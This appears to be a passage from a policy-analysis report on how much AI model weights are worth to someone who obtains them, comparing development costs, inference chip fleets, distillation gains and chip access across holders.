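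Language models are unlikely to allow such a clean transfer. Ord says it is not at all clear that repeated distillation will work for them. The gains could run out early, or each round could need a larger model. Newer models reach the same scores with fewer output tokens. GPT-6 Astra matched Claude Fable 5.1 on Artificial Analysis' main index with 27,000 output tokens per task instead of 78,000, and it used a third as many tokens as OpenAI's previous model on programming tasks. But Astra and Fable come from different companies, and Astra's price per token is 2.5 times its predecessor's, so neither result shows how much of the saving came from distillation.

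### Holding the weights without a training budget

Someone who obtains a model's weights avoids the whole cost of developing the model, not just the cost of the final training run. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure rose from $433 million in 2023 to an annual rate of nearly $40 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Part of that spending goes to serving customers, but a newcomer would still need billions of dollars to repeat the research.

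The holder of the weights still needs chips to run each copy of the model. The table compares OpenAI's inference fleet in autumn 2025 with two hypothetical holders of a model like GPT-5. It uses a rental price of $2 per chip-hour and Epoch AI's estimates for the fleet, which imply 460 tokens a second per H100-equivalent.

| | Small holder | Large holder | Developer's inference fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
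| H100-equivalents | 100 | 100,000 | 480,000 |
| Copies at 50 tokens a second | 920 | 920,000 | 4.4 million |
| Tasks a day at 1,000 tokens each | 4 million | 4 billion | 19 billion |
| Tasks a day at 100,000 tokens each | 40,000 | 40 million | 190 million |
| Chip rental per year | $1.75 million | $1.75 billion | $8.4 billion |

The large holder can run about a fifth as many copies as the developer, and the small holder 1/4,800 as many. Longer reasoning doesn't change those shares, because it reduces the number of tasks everyone can complete by the same factor. The drop in absolute numbers matters more, since forty thousand difficult tasks a day is plenty for a research group but too few to support a mass-market product.

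The small holder would probably do worse than the table suggests, because it could not fill the large batches that make serving cheap. A holder with only one job may pay a hundred times as much per token as the developer. If the problem can be divided, running many copies on it in parallel avoids some of that extra cost.

The same chips can run many more copies of a model that is cheaper to run. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimate from projected memory shipments that the computing hardware produced over the next two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents on today's most capable models, or billions on cheaper ones. Someone with few chips could therefore be better off holding the weights of a somewhat weaker model that is cheaper to run.

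Access to chips is also very uneven. About 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. If those shares applied to the world's 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026, China would have had about 1.5 million, slightly fewer than OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. A holder who buys no more chips also falls behind quickly. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li) measures the growth in the world's capacity to run agents. If the developer's fleet grew at that rate, the large holder's share would drop from 21% to under 5% within a year.

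### What the weights are worth

Most people who want to use a model can buy its output, so the weights save them only the seller's margin. An organisation that the developer won't serve, or that needs more than the developer can supply, would otherwise have to build a model of its own. When both options are open, a buyer would take the cheaper one, which gives an upper limit:

Value of the weights ≤ the smaller of (development cost) and (tokens used × (price − serving cost))

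This assumes that the holder can serve tokens as cheaply as the developer. The small holder would spend $1.75 million to produce a year's tokens. Buying them would cost $3.5 million at a 50% gross margin and $11.7 million at 85%, so the weights are worth between $1.75 million and $10 million a year. The large holder would save a thousand times as much, so the weights could be worth several billion dollars to it, but no more than the cost of developing the model.

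The argument for valuing the weights very highly starts from how little it costs to run copies of a model. At Epoch AI's median estimate, 480,000 chips do the work of 7 million people on tasks that models can already do. At that rate, the small holder's 100 chips would replace about 1,500 people for $1.75 million a year, or $1,200 each. The 90% range runs from roughly 80 to 60,000 people, but even at the low end the cost would be only about $21,000 per person. Anyone who thinks AI will soon do most office work has reason to regard the weights as among a company's most valuable assets.

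Ord argues that heavy inference somewhat reduces the value of stolen weights. In the GovAI report's scenario, with training at the level of GPT-5 and 100 times the inference per task, the thief still faces the full cost of running the model, which is much larger than the saving on training. The invented company spends $100 million on R&D compute and $30 million on lifetime inference, so having the weights saves 77% of the total. If each task took 100 times the inference, serving the same number of tasks would cost $3 billion, and the weights would save only 3%.

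The saving is $100 million in both cases. Heavy inference makes the weights a smaller part of the total bill, but they cost just as much to replace. Because each task uses more tokens, a holder of the weights also saves more by not paying the seller's margin. Ord's conclusion is strongest for a competitor that wants to serve a mass market but cannot get the chips it needs.

Current conditions in the chip market support Ord's view. Epoch AI found that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the world's capacity to produce them. Someone who held the weights but had no chips would have to outbid companies such as Anthropic, which paid well above its long-term rates for extra capacity in the third quarter of 2026. Weights also lose value over time. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than prices did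 for any earlier transformative technology. A holder who waits a year for chips may therefore find the same ability on sale for a fraction of the price.

Ord makes an exception for someone with only a few important tasks, who needs few chips. If more inference makes a model more capable, more models become good enough for a dangerous purpose, and someone who needs only a few answers can afford the inference. Bogaart and colleagues describe a test that supports this. GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, did expert-level security work on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 per version, which would rent one eight-chip server for less than three days.

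Inference during training raises the value of the weights. When a company spends billions of dollars on practice attempts, the weights store what the model learned from them, and anyone who copies the weights gets the benefit without paying for the attempts. If later models also need fewer tokens per answer, whoever holds their weights needs fewer chips to run them.
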